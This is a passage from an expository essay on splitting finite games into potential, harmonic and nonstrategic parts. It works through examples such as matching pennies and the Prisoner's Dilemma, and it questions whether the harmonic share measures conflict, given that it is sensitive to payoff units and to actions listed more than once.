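# Splitting Multi-Agent Incentives into Potential and Cyclic Parts as a Measure of Conflict

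## Games, incentives and what a measure of conflict should capture

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A recurring task is to measure how far the parties' incentives align or conflict. One possible measure, available since 2010, uses linear algebra to split any finite game into three parts. In the "potential" part, all incentives follow one common function. In the "harmonic" part, incentives form cycles. In the remainder, no player's own choice affects that player's payoff. Many researchers who use this technique interpret the potential part as common interest and the harmonic part as conflict.

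Whether the harmonic part measures conflict matters in practice. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models of interacting vehicles replace the real game with the nearest potential game and drop the rest. If the dropped part is the conflict, these models leave out what their users most need to see. If it is something else, people could see a small harmonic part and wrongly conclude that there is little conflict.

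### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every action profile. An action profile is a combination of actions, one per player, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player values the result.

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

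| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose both coins show heads. Column is losing, so it switches to tails and raises its payoff from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Now Row is losing, so it switches to tails and also gains 2. Column then switches back to heads and Row follows, each gaining 2 again, and both coins again show heads. This is an improvement cycle, a closed sequence of one-player changes that each strictly benefit the player who makes them. The cycle passes through all four profiles, so in every profile one player can gain by switching.

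A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, in which each player picks a single action. Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. Their payoffs are then averages. If Column shows heads half the time, Row averages 0 with either side of the coin, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Two players who each toss a fair coin are therefore in equilibrium, and this game has no other equilibrium.

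The Prisoner's Dilemma has a quite different shape.

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises Row's payoff from 3 to 5 if Column cooperates and from 0 to 1 if Column defects. Column's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

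Common-interest games and zero-sum games are the obvious extremes. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff at every profile. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero at every profile, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Matching pennies is zero-sum. The Prisoner's Dilemma is neither, since its payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the cell.

Potential games, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, are less obvious and matter more here. A game is a potential game if a single function φ of the action profile records every player's gain from changing its own action. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i, x and y for two of that player's actions, and z for whatever the others do. The condition is

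uᵢ(y, z) − uᵢ(x, z) = φ(y, z) − φ(x, z)

for every player i and every choice of x, y and z. The players' payoffs may differ from φ and from one another; only the changes have to agree.

An example is the "battle of the sexes" in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010). Two people choose between opera and football. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different events, both get nothing. We can set φ to 2 when they go together, 0 when each goes alone to their own favourite, and −1 when each goes alone to the other's favourite. Whenever one player switches events, that player's gain or loss then equals the change in φ. For example, a player who is alone at the other's favourite and switches to join the partner gains 3, and φ also rises by 3, from −1 to 2.

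If a game has a potential φ, a profile where φ is highest must be a pure equilibrium, because no player can raise φ further by changing strategy alone. The gains along any closed sequence of one-player changes must also add up to zero, because φ returns to its starting value. In matching pennies, the gains around the cycle add up to 8, so the game has no potential.

### The claim that the harmonic part is the conflict

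Candogan and colleagues proved that every finite game is the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part. In the nonstrategic part, each player's payoff depends only on what the others do. In the harmonic part, the gains and losses from all unilateral changes of strategy sum to zero at every profile. Matching pennies has this property. When both coins show heads, Column would gain 2 by switching to tails and Row would lose 2 by doing so, and the other three profiles balance in the same way.

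They then interpreted the potential part as the interactions that could be rewritten so that all players share a single payoff, and the harmonic part as "the conflicts between the interests of the players". They introduced this as an intuition and supported it with theorems about equilibria. A potential game has the same equilibria as the game in which every player receives φ. Harmonic games, outside a negligible set of exceptions, have no pure equilibrium.

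Later work turned the intuition into a scale. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) describe the split as placing all games on a spectrum from "fully aligned", when the harmonic part is zero, to "fully anti-aligned", when the potential part is zero. In *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that harmonic games, not zero-sum games, correctly capture conflicting interests. Their reason is that some zero-sum games are also potential games, whereas a game can be both potential and harmonic only if no player has an incentive to choose one action over another.

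Other papers have since adopted this vocabulary. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes interests in harmonic games as "fundamentally anti-aligned", and *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) uses much the same terms. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) derives a number from the split, though as a measure of how close a game is to a potential game. Lin and colleagues are more cautious still, saying only that the split separates what a common objective can represent (the potential part) from what it cannot (the harmonic part).

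That cautious wording is true by construction, but the stronger wording needs a further step. The argument from overlapping classes establishes that harmonic games are the proper complement of potential games. It makes them the games of conflict only if having a potential amounts to having aligned interests. The battle of the sexes gives some reason to doubt that it does, since the players have a common potential φ but prefer different outcomes.

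### Three questions inside one word

People use "conflict" for at least three things, and they can come apart.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players partly agree on how to rank the outcomes. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each of the other two outcomes is the best for one player and the worst for the other. We can see this from the payoffs alone, without considering what each player is able to change.

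Players can rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order and still have incentives to deviate that follow a single function, because those incentives depend only on what each player gains by its own moves. Suppose two players each have a button that transfers one unit of payoff from the other player to the one who presses. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the players rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order. Yet each gains 1 by pressing, whatever the other does, so the number of pressed buttons is a potential that both players' incentives follow.

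*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies a class of games that are strategically equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game. The button game is one of them. Two games are strategically equivalent here if any change of strategy by one player brings that player the same gain in both. An observer who sees only those gains therefore cannot tell whether the players' interests are identical or directly opposed.

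Potential games have the best guarantees that play will settle as players adjust their behaviour over many rounds. In matching pennies, by contrast, a standard family of no-regret methods (learning whose average payoff catches up with that of the best fixed action in hindsight) keeps returning near its starting point when play runs in continuous time. This cycling is not a reliable sign of conflict, because it depends on the learner as well as on the game. Legacci and colleagues, in the paper on no-regret learning, prove that the same methods converge to an equilibrium in every harmonic game, including matching pennies, once they include a suitable forward-looking step. Adding that step leaves the payoffs, and so the conflict between the players, unchanged.

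Play can also settle in a game that has no potential. In the smallest game that Lin and colleagues study, two vehicles each claim low or high priority at a junction. The vehicle with the higher claim goes first, vehicle A goes first on a tie, and the one that waits loses 1. If both claims start low, B gains 1 by raising its claim, A then gains 1 by raising its own, and after that neither can improve. B and then A can return to the start by lowering their claims, and neither gains or loses by doing so. The gains around this loop add up to 2. They would add up to 0 if the game had a potential, so the game has a harmonic part. It still has no improvement cycle, so any sequence of strictly improving moves ends.

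Candogan and colleagues construct the split entirely from what players gain by deviating, so it directly answers the question about incentives. But people usually interpret it as answering the question about rankings, and researchers often use it to try to answer the question about learning.

### What to ask of a measure

A measure of conflict should get the clear cases right. Common-interest games belong at the aligned end. Most people would put zero-sum games at the opposite end, while the strongest version of the claim puts harmonic games there. Both choices place matching pennies at the conflict end, but they differ on the button game, where each player's only available move is to take from the other. Anyone who places the button game at the aligned end needs to justify that without appealing to the measure itself.

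A measure of conflict should not depend on arbitrary units. Payoffs in game theory usually have no natural scale, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves that player's preferences and choices unchanged. However, rescaling one player's payoffs can change the split into potential and cyclic parts. In *Decomposition of games*, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019) double Row's payoffs in matching pennies and find that the equilibrium stays the same while the parts change. If both players' payoffs are in dollars, and a dollar means the same to each, the ratio between their stakes is meaningful and a measure may use it. But this comparability has to be an explicit assumption, because the payoff table doesn't establish it.

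A measure of conflict also shouldn't depend on how many times an action is listed. Suppose Row can show tails with either hand. Row now has three actions, but the two ways of showing tails lead to the same payoffs, so the contest is unchanged. In equilibrium Column still mixes evenly, and Row still shows tails half the time, using the two hands in any proportion. Abdou and colleagues show that adding the duplicate action nevertheless changes the standard split. This matters for a language model that can phrase one bid in many ways, because the number of listed actions is then largely up to whoever writes the list.

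Conflict is also hard to compare across games of different sizes, for example when asking whether a third bidder makes an auction more adversarial or whether a fleet of eight vehicles is worse than a pair. Abdou and colleagues observe that, in the original construction, the split of a game has no connection to the split of a larger game made by adding an action, because the two lie in linear spaces of different dimension. Dividing by a total gives each game a number between 0 and 1, but these numbers need not be comparable. Lin and colleagues use such ratios and treat them as comparable across designs only under stated conditions.

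Finally, the measure should be informative about what players do or what damage results. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an index of conflict of interest based on how much of two players' joint demand cannot be met, and he expected more conflictful behaviour where the index was higher. Mohr and Hausken (1996), in *Conflict, interest and strategy*, replied that players with less compatible preferences are not necessarily more inclined to challenge each other.

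Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, separates latent conflict of interest from overt conflictful behaviour. Suppose two players favour different equilibria and each can hold out or give in. Axelrod's index rises as a stand-off becomes less harmful to the players. Hausken argues that conflict should fall, because a player who sees that the opponent loses nothing by holding out will expect the opponent to do so, and will concede. Both views are reasonable, but they reach opposite conclusions about the same change in payoffs because Axelrod was thinking of incompatible wishes and Hausken of how often players openly disagree.

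Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, report experimental evidence that lower values of their index go with more cooperative play in well-known classes of games. Harm is harder to capture, and measuring it conflicts with the requirement that units should not matter. Multiplying every payoff in matching pennies by a million leaves a unit-free measure unchanged, although the loser now loses a million times as much.

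## How a game is split into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

### From payoffs to a flow

Candogan and colleagues first represent the game as a graph in which each node is an action profile. An edge joins two profiles when exactly one player acts differently in them, so each edge corresponds to one player. A two-by-two game has four nodes and four edges, which form a square. A game with three players and two actions each has 8 nodes and 12 edges, which form a cube.

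Each edge then gets a number, the gain to the player who moves along it. If the edge from profile p to profile q belongs to player i, the number is

X(p, q) = uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(p)

and moving back along the edge reverses its sign. The full list of these numbers is the incentive flow. The name suggests water in pipes, with incentive running towards the profile that the mover prefers. But incentive can pile up at a node, as water in a closed system of pipes cannot. A pure equilibrium is a node where it does so, because no edge leads out of it at a gain.

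The flow holds less information than the payoff table. Adding an amount to one player's payoff that depends only on what the others do leaves the flow unchanged, because every gain is a difference between two payoffs with the others' actions held fixed, and the added amount cancels. In one of Candogan and colleagues' examples, the row player in the battle of the sexes receives 1 extra whenever the column player chooses opera. The payoff table changes, but the flow and the equilibria stay the same.

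The nonstrategic part of a game is each player's average payoff over its own actions, calculated separately for each combination of the other players' actions. The flow leaves this part out. Subtracting it from the game gives a "normalised" game, in which each player's payoffs across its own actions add up to zero whatever the others do. Each flow that a game can produce corresponds to exactly one normalised game.

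In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's average payoff is 4 when Column cooperates and 0.5 when Column defects. Subtracting these averages leaves Row with −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when Column cooperates, and −0.5 and 0.5 when Column defects. The nonstrategic part now contains the entire 3.5 drop in Row's average payoff caused by Column's defection.

### Fitting a common function

Any function φ that assigns a number to each profile also produces a flow, called its gradient: the number on the edge from p to q is φ(q) − φ(p). A game is a potential game exactly when its incentive flow is the gradient of some φ. For any other game, the method looks for the φ whose gradient comes closest. It uses least squares, choosing φ to minimise the sum over all edges of

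(X(p, q) − [φ(q) − φ(p)])²

with each edge counted once. The gradient of the best φ is the potential part of the flow, and whatever remains is the harmonic part. Adding a constant to φ changes nothing, and apart from that the best φ is unique.

At the best fit, the remainder has zero divergence at every node, where divergence is the total flow in minus the total flow out. Raising φ slightly at one node increases the fitted flow on every edge into that node and decreases it on every edge out. To first order, the squared error therefore changes in proportion to the remainder's divergence at that node. If the divergence were not zero, a small change in φ would improve the fit. Zero divergence at every node is the balance of gains and losses that defines a harmonic game.

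In the junction game of Lin and colleagues, vehicles A and B claim priority, and A goes first on a tie. The game illustrates both parts. The best φ is 0 when both claims are low, ½ when one is high, and 1 when both are high. Going once round the square, starting with both claims low, gives these numbers.

| Move | Gain to the mover | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B raises its claim | 1 | ½ | ½ |
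| A raises its claim | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| B lowers its claim | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| A lowers its claim | 0 | −½ | ½ |

Lin and colleagues interpret the potential part as the common incentive to raise one's claim and the harmonic part as a circulation that records who goes first. But the two parts are components of a number, and neither has to match any player's motive. In the third row, B is indifferent to lowering its claim once both are high, yet the split represents this as a loss of ½ and a gain of ½.

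The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that their edge-by-edge products sum to zero. This holds in every game because the sum equals φ times the divergence of the harmonic part, added over all nodes, and the divergence is zero at each node. The squared sizes of the two parts therefore add up to the squared size of the whole flow, as in Pythagoras' theorem. In the junction game, the potential energy is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the harmonic energy is also 1, which together equal the whole flow's squared size of 1² + 1² = 2.

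Harmonic energy is therefore the smallest squared error with which any potential game can approximate the real one. Candogan and colleagues use this to show that, at an equilibrium of the nearest potential game, no player in the real game can gain more than 2α/√h by deviating, where α is the square root of the harmonic energy and h is the smallest number of actions that any player has. This bound is loose. For matching pennies it is about 5.7, although no player can ever gain more than 2.

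### Why two parts are enough

A flow on an arbitrary graph needs three parts, because it can also circulate around triangles. The sum of a flow around a triangle is called its curl. In *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, Lim (2015) compares a flow of 2 along each edge of a triangle, which has curl 6, with a flow of 2 along each edge of a square, which has no curl because a square contains no triangles. The flow on the square isn't a gradient either, because it is the same as the flow of matching pennies, which has no potential.

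The game graph does contain triangles once some player has three or more actions. Each of them belongs to a single player, however. If one player moves from p to q and a different player moves from q to r, then p and r differ in two players' actions and no edge joins them. Around a triangle p, q, r that belongs to player i, the gains are

[uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(p)] + [uᵢ(r) − uᵢ(q)] + [uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(r)] = 0.

While the other players' actions stay fixed, each of a player's own actions has one fixed payoff, so the player cannot profit by cycling through them. The curl part is therefore zero in every game, leaving only the gradient and harmonic parts. A circulation needs at least two players who move in turn, so a one-player game always has a potential.

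### The origin in physics and ranking

The method is much older than its use in games. Helmholtz's theorem in fluid mechanics splits a flow into a part without rotation, a part without sources or sinks, and a harmonic part that has neither. Hodge's theorem generalises it to curved spaces of any dimension. On a finite graph, both reduce to linear algebra. Lim derives the decomposition from two matrices whose product is zero, which here means that a gradient has no curl.

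*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* by Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied the decomposition from physics to preferences. They wanted to rank items such as films using ratings from people who had each seen only a few. *Hodge decomposition in data analysis* (Lim, 2014) describes a Netflix data set with 480,189 users and 17,770 films, where 98.82% of the possible ratings are missing. Comparing films in pairs helps a great deal, because only 0.22% of the pairs have no user who rated both.

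Jiang and colleagues make each film a node and put the average difference in ratings on the edge between two films. The least-squares φ gives each film a score, which determines its rank. The size of the remainder serves as a "certificate of reliability". If the remainder is large, the comparisons form cycles, such as a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, and no ranking represents them well.

Candogan and colleagues cite this work and apply its method to games, where the remainder has a different meaning. In ranking, a cycle shows that no single order fits the data. Jiang and colleagues point out that one person who judges by several criteria can also produce cycles, so a cycle need not come from disagreement between people. The mathematics is the same in both settings, so it alone does not show that a cycle in a game is a conflict.

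The edges also differ from those in a ranking problem, where every edge measures the same kind of thing. In a game, neighbouring edges can record different players' gains, and least squares adds the squares of these gains as if they were in the same units. Weighting every edge equally is also a choice, and Abdou and colleagues develop a weighted generalisation of the split.

### Every two-by-two game at once

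With two players and two actions each, we can carry out the whole calculation by hand. Let x be +1 or −1 for Row's two actions and y be +1 or −1 for Column's. Each player's payoff takes four values, so four coefficients describe it exactly:

u₁ = m₁ + a₁x + b₁y + k₁xy

u₂ = m₂ + a₂y + b₂x + k₂xy

Here m is the player's average payoff. The own effect a is what the player's own action contributes on average, and the outside effect b is what the other player's action contributes. The interaction k is what the combination of the two actions contributes, and it is positive if the player does better when x and y have the same sign.

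When Row switches from −1 to +1, its gain is 2a₁ + 2k₁y. When Column does so, its gain is 2a₂ + 2k₂x. The coefficients m and b have already cancelled. Now try a potential of the form φ = αx + βy + κxy, where α, β and κ are numbers to choose. Its gradient is 2α + 2κy on Row's edges and 2β + 2κx on Column's. Adding the squared differences over all four edges gives a total error of

8(a₁ − α)² + 8(a₂ − β)² + 8(k₁ − κ)² + 8(k₂ − κ)².

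The first two terms vanish if α = a₁ and β = a₂. The last two pull κ towards k₁ and towards k₂, and the best compromise is the average of the two. The results are:

- potential: φ = a₁x + a₂y + (k₁ + k₂)xy/2
- potential energy: 8(a₁² + a₂²) + 4(k₁ + k₂)²
- harmonic energy: 4(k₁ − k₂)²

In matching pennies, with heads as +1, Row's payoff is xy and Column's is −xy, so k₁ = 1, k₂ = −1 and every other coefficient is zero. The potential is zero everywhere and the harmonic energy is 4 × 2² = 16. This agrees with the direct count of four edges with a gain of 2 each. The next table repeats this calculation for the other small games discussed so far, with +1 standing for opera, defecting, pressing the button and claiming high priority.

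| Game | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | k₁, k₂ | Potential energy | Harmonic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 16 |
| Battle of the sexes | ¼, −¼ | ¼, −¼ | 5/4, 5/4 | 26 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | ¾, ¾ | −7/4, −7/4 | −¼, −¼ | 10 | 0 |
| Button game | ½, ½ | −½, −½ | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Junction game | ¼, ¼ | −¼, −¼ | ¼, −¼ | 1 | 1 |

Neither energy contains b, even though b is the largest of the three effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, b is the average harm that each player's defection does to the other.

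The harmonic energy depends only on the difference between the two interactions, k₁ and k₂. Every symmetric two-by-two game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, has k₁ = k₂ and is therefore a potential game, even if its outcome is bad for the players.

A difference between k₁ and k₂ also doesn't require opposition. Suppose Row gets xy and Column always gets 0. Column has no stake in the game, so the players' interests don't conflict, yet the potential and harmonic energies are both 4, the same even balance as in the junction game. If both players want to match but Row cares three times as much, with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1, the potential energy is 64 and the harmonic energy is 16, as large as in matching pennies. In two-by-two games the harmonic part measures how far the interactions fail to be mutual, with opposition as the extreme case and indifference on one side as a milder one.

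### More players and more actions

Lin and colleagues extend the rule that the potential averages the interactions to any number of players with equally many actions. Each player's payoff can be split into effects of single actions, pairs of actions, triples and so on. The potential includes the full effect of each player's own action on their payoff. For a pair of players, it includes the average of their two interactions, and for a triple, the average of their three. The harmonic part consists of the deviations from these averages. When players have different numbers of actions, Candogan and colleagues' general formula implies an average weighted by those numbers, so a player with more actions has more influence on the potential.

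In their road-sharing game, three drivers each choose one of two roads. Driver s loses 2 for each other driver on its road. When d₁ and d₂ share a road, d₁ loses 1 and d₂ gains 1. Neither d₁ nor d₂ cares where s is. The effects d₁ and d₂ have on each other are exactly opposite, so they average to zero and go entirely into the harmonic part. The interactions between s and the other two are one-sided, so half of each goes into the potential. The fitted potential therefore treats d₁ and d₂ as if they also wanted to avoid s.

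The harmonic part of this game is a single loop through six of the eight profiles, with a value of 2 on every edge. Suppose all three drivers start on the same road. First s leaves, then d₁ leaves to get away from d₂, and then d₂ follows d₁. All three are now on the other road, and the same sequence of moves repeats. Each move raises the payoff of the driver who makes it. The potential energy is 16 and the harmonic energy is 24. One-sided interest accounts for 16 of the harmonic energy, and the opposed interests of d₁ and d₂ account for the other 8.

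With two players and more than two actions, the split can also separate a cycle from an advantage that one action has on average. Candogan and colleagues decompose a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the three kinds of win can pay different amounts. Suppose paper beating rock pays 6 and the other two wins pay 3, with the loser paying the winner. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 4. The potential part gives each player 1 for choosing paper, 0 for scissors and −1 for rock, whatever the opponent does. The harmonic energy is 576 and the potential energy is 36. The game is zero-sum but not purely harmonic, because paper is a better choice than rock against an opponent who picks at random.

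Computing the split requires only solving a system of linear equations, but that system can be large. Four players with five actions each have 625 profiles and 5,000 edges, so a matrix that projects one flow onto another has 25 million entries. Candogan and colleagues note that solving for φ on the nodes takes less computation. The matrices depend only on the numbers of players and actions, so they can be calculated once and reused for every game of the same shape. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, preparing them took two to three minutes for three players with 12 actions each or four players with 7.

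### Properties of harmonic games

A game is harmonic if its potential part is zero, whatever its nonstrategic part. Candogan and colleagues prove several facts about such games, most of which follow quickly from the zero divergence.

At a pure equilibrium, each player's gain from switching to any other action is zero or negative. In a harmonic game these gains must add up to zero, so each of them is zero. A pure equilibrium can therefore exist only where every player is indifferent between all of its actions. Almost any small change to the payoffs that keeps the game harmonic breaks this indifference, which is why harmonic games are said to "generically" have no pure equilibrium.

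In a harmonic game, uniform play, in which every player picks each of its actions with equal probability, is always an equilibrium. The divergence is zero at every profile, so it adds up to zero over all the profiles in which player i plays a given action r. An edge between two of these profiles counts once as an inflow and once as an outflow, so it cancels. That leaves only player i's own moves away from r, and the gains from these moves must add up to zero over all combinations of the others' actions. So when the others play uniformly, r earns the average payoff of all i's actions. This is true of each of i's actions, so they all earn the same and i has no reason to prefer any of them.

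A harmonic game can have equilibria other than uniform play. If one player has two actions and the other has three, the second player has a continuum of equilibrium strategies. If a game has two players with the same number of actions, uniform play is generically the only equilibrium. It is also generically the only correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator may send the players coordinated recommendations that neither wants to disobey, so a mediator cannot help the players in such a game.

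The last property links harmonic games to zero-sum games. In a normalised harmonic game, the players' payoffs, each multiplied by that player's number of actions, add up to zero at every profile. If all players have equally many actions, the game is therefore zero-sum. If one player has two actions and the other has three, the first might win 3 wherever the second loses 2, so they are still directly opposed, but on different scales. These zero sums are guaranteed only for the normalised game, because adding a nonstrategic part can change them.

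### The size of each class

Specifying a game takes one number per player per profile, so a game with n players and N profiles takes nN numbers. The split divides these among the three parts. The potential part takes N − 1, which is one value of φ per profile, minus one because adding a constant to φ doesn't change the game. The nonstrategic part takes one number for each player and each combination of the others' actions, for a total of S. The harmonic part takes the remaining (n − 1)N − S + 1. These counts are the dimensions of the three subspaces.

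| Game | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 players, 3 actions each | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 players, 10 actions each | 99 | 81 | 20 |
| 3 players, 2 actions each | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 players, 2 actions each | 1,023 | 4,097 | 5,120 |

The first row matches the two-by-two formulas. The potential part depends on a₁, a₂ and k₁ + k₂, the harmonic part on k₁ − k₂, and the nonstrategic part on m₁, m₂, b₁ and b₂.

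If all payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution and all players have equally many actions, the average energy of each part is proportional to its dimension. Harmonic energy then makes up 25% of the average combined potential and harmonic energy in two-by-two games, 45% with two players and ten actions each, and 80% with ten players and two actions each. The share is higher in the larger games because they have more independent ways to lack a potential, not because their players are more hostile.

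Zero-sum games drawn at random also become more harmonic as the number of actions grows, for a similar reason. For two players with h actions each, Candogan and colleagues find that zero-sum games form a space of dimension h². Those that are also harmonic have dimension h² − 2h + 2, and those that are also potential games have dimension 2h − 1. These dimensions are 4, 2 and 3 with two actions each, and 100, 82 and 19 with ten. In any zero-sum game between two players, the players' interactions are exact opposites, so the potential part contains only own effects. With independent draws, harmonic energy averages half of the total for two actions and 90% for ten, although the players' payoffs are exactly opposed in both cases.

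## Turning the split into a number: payoff units, duplicate actions and game size

The split gives every game two energies, but a scale from aligned to opposed interests needs a single number. The simplest is the harmonic share, the fraction of the squared incentive flow that lies in the harmonic part:

harmonic share = harmonic energy / (harmonic energy + potential energy)

The harmonic share is 0 for a potential game and 1 for a harmonic game. It is ½ for the junction game, where both energies equal 1.

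*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* uses a different index, called potentialness. It runs in the other direction and compares the sizes of the two parts, which are the square roots of the energies:

potentialness = √(potential energy) / (√(potential energy) + √(harmonic energy))

If s is the harmonic share and P is the potentialness, the conversion is

P = √(1 − s) / (√(1 − s) + √s) and s = (1 − P)² / (P² + (1 − P)²).

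Higher potentialness always means a lower harmonic share, so the two indices rank games in opposite order and contain the same information. But their values are easy to misread side by side. Both are ½ for the junction game, while a potentialness of 0.9 corresponds to a harmonic share of only 0.012, because the harmonic share uses squared sizes, which shrink the smaller part relative to the larger one. The paper on potentialness reports 0.94 for a version of the battle of the sexes that is not quite a potential game, and 0.36 for the Shapley game, a three-action game with no pure equilibrium. The corresponding harmonic shares are about 0.004 and 0.76.

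Neither ratio reflects the size of the stakes, because multiplying every payoff by c multiplies both energies by c². *The Network HHD* (2020), which applies the same kind of decomposition to tournaments, illustrates the problem with three competitors in a circle, each favored to beat the next. If each wins 99% of the time, the size of the cyclic part is 7.96. At 51%, it is 0.07. The cyclic part relative to the total is 1 in both tournaments, although the results in the second are close to coin tosses.

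The raw energies are flawed too, because they grow with the number of profiles. Suppose matching pennies gains a bystander whose two actions affect no one's payoff. Each outcome of the original game now appears twice in the payoff table, so the harmonic energy doubles to 32, while the harmonic share stays at 1.

### Rescaling one player's payoffs

For two players with two actions each, the formulas for the two energies give

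harmonic share = (k₁ − k₂)² / (2(a₁² + a₂² + k₁² + k₂²)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the own effects and k₁ and k₂ the interactions. In matching pennies the own effects are zero and the interactions are 1 and −1. In pure coordination, where both players win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ, the interactions are 1 and 1. Multiplying Row's payoffs by k changes the first interaction to k, which gives

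- matching pennies: harmonic share = (k + 1)² / (2(k² + 1))
- pure coordination: harmonic share = (k − 1)² / (2(k² + 1))

| Row's payoffs multiplied by | Matching pennies | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both games keep the same best responses and equilibria in every row of the table, yet their harmonic shares start at opposite ends of the scale and end up close together. When k is 10, the interactions are 10 and −1 in matching pennies and 10 and 1 in pure coordination. The best-fitting potential uses their average, which is 4.5 in the first game and 5.5 in the second, so it hardly matters whether Column wants to match or to mismatch. As k grows, both games approach one in which only Row has a stake, and that game has a harmonic share of ½. Potentialness is a function of the harmonic share, so it has the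 same problem, with values at k = 10 of 0.45 for matching pennies and 0.55 for pure coordination.

If the players' payoffs share a unit, Row has ten times as much at stake and the 0.60 is not a mistake. But payoffs in game theory are usually utilities, which represent a player's preferences between gambles and have no natural unit. Two analysts could describe the same two people correctly but report 1.00 and 0.60 because they chose different units.

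This is the old economic problem of comparing utilities between people. Narens and Luce (1983) trace it in game theory to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who interpreted payoffs as expected utilities and also let players in a coalition transfer utility to one another. Narens and Luce note that many economic theorists have argued that such comparisons are impossible. The harmonic share requires such a comparison because it adds the squares of different players' gains.

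### Three ways to obtain a common unit

One approach is to standardise each player's payoffs before computing the split. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* studies such methods for combining the preferences of different people, or the verdicts of different moral theories. It favours giving every utility function the same variance, on the grounds that this gives everyone an equal say. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes alternatives, including methods based on the distance from a function's minimum to its maximum or from its mean to its maximum. These methods can give different results, so the split no longer depends on the payoff units but does depend on which statistic is used to standardise them.

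For games, a natural version divides each player's payoffs by the size of that player's part of the incentive flow, so that all players contribute equal energy. Matching pennies then scores 1 and pure coordination 0 for every k. But this scaling can give a positive score to games that previously scored 0. Suppose both players receive the payoff xy + 3y, where x is Row's action and y is Column's. Their interests are identical, so the ordinary harmonic share is 0. Column's action affects the payoff more than Row's does, and Column's part of the flow therefore has ten times the energy of Row's. Equalising the two parts divides Column's payoffs by √10 relative to Row's, which raises the harmonic share to 0.12.

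A measure that gives matching pennies and pure coordination different scores also cannot be both independent of each player's payoff units and continuous in the payoffs. Suppose Row wants to match and plays for 1, while Column plays for a tiny amount ε. If Column wants to mismatch, the game is matching pennies with Column's payoffs rescaled. If Column wants to match, it is pure coordination with the same rescaling. A measure that does not depend on each player's units must therefore score the two games as ordinary matching pennies and ordinary pure coordination, however small ε is. But as ε shrinks to zero, both games approach the same game, in which Column is indifferent, so the measure jumps from one end of the scale to the other when a negligible preference changes direction. The ordinary harmonic share changes smoothly here and is close to ½ on both sides.

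Units can also come from behaviour. Lin and colleagues consider log-linear learning, in which one player at a time revises its action. The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in payoff times a constant β, which is the same for all players. They prove that the harmonic share is the relative squared error of the best model that explains these log-odds by a common objective, with every possible one-player move weighted equally. A gain of 2 then means the same for both players because it shifts the odds of their choices by the same factor. We could in principle estimate this unit by watching the players. But it measures how sharply a player responds to a payoff difference, and a player can respond sharply to something that matters little to it.

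The remaining option is to assume an exchange rate and state it. Calculating the harmonic share for several plausible rates would show how much the share depends on that assumption.

### Listing an action twice

In the version of matching pennies where Row can show tails with either hand, Row's moves between heads and either version of tails contribute four edges with a gain or loss of 2, and Column's moves contribute three. Moving between the two versions of tails changes neither player's payoff, so the squared flow is 7 × 2² = 28. The best-fitting potential is no longer zero. It is 0.6 when both coins show heads, −0.6 when Row shows heads and Column tails, 0.2 when Row shows tails and Column heads, and −0.2 when both show tails. Its energy is 2.4, which leaves 25.6 for the harmonic part and a harmonic share of 25.6/28, or about 0.91.

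The potential appears because the split gives every listed action equal weight. Two of Row's three actions are now tails, so Column does better with heads if Row picks from the list at random. The split counts this advantage as an effect of Column's own action, although no sensible Row would choose that way.

Further copies make this worse. If the table lists tails r times and heads once, the same calculation gives

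harmonic share = 16r / ((r + 3)(3r + 1)).

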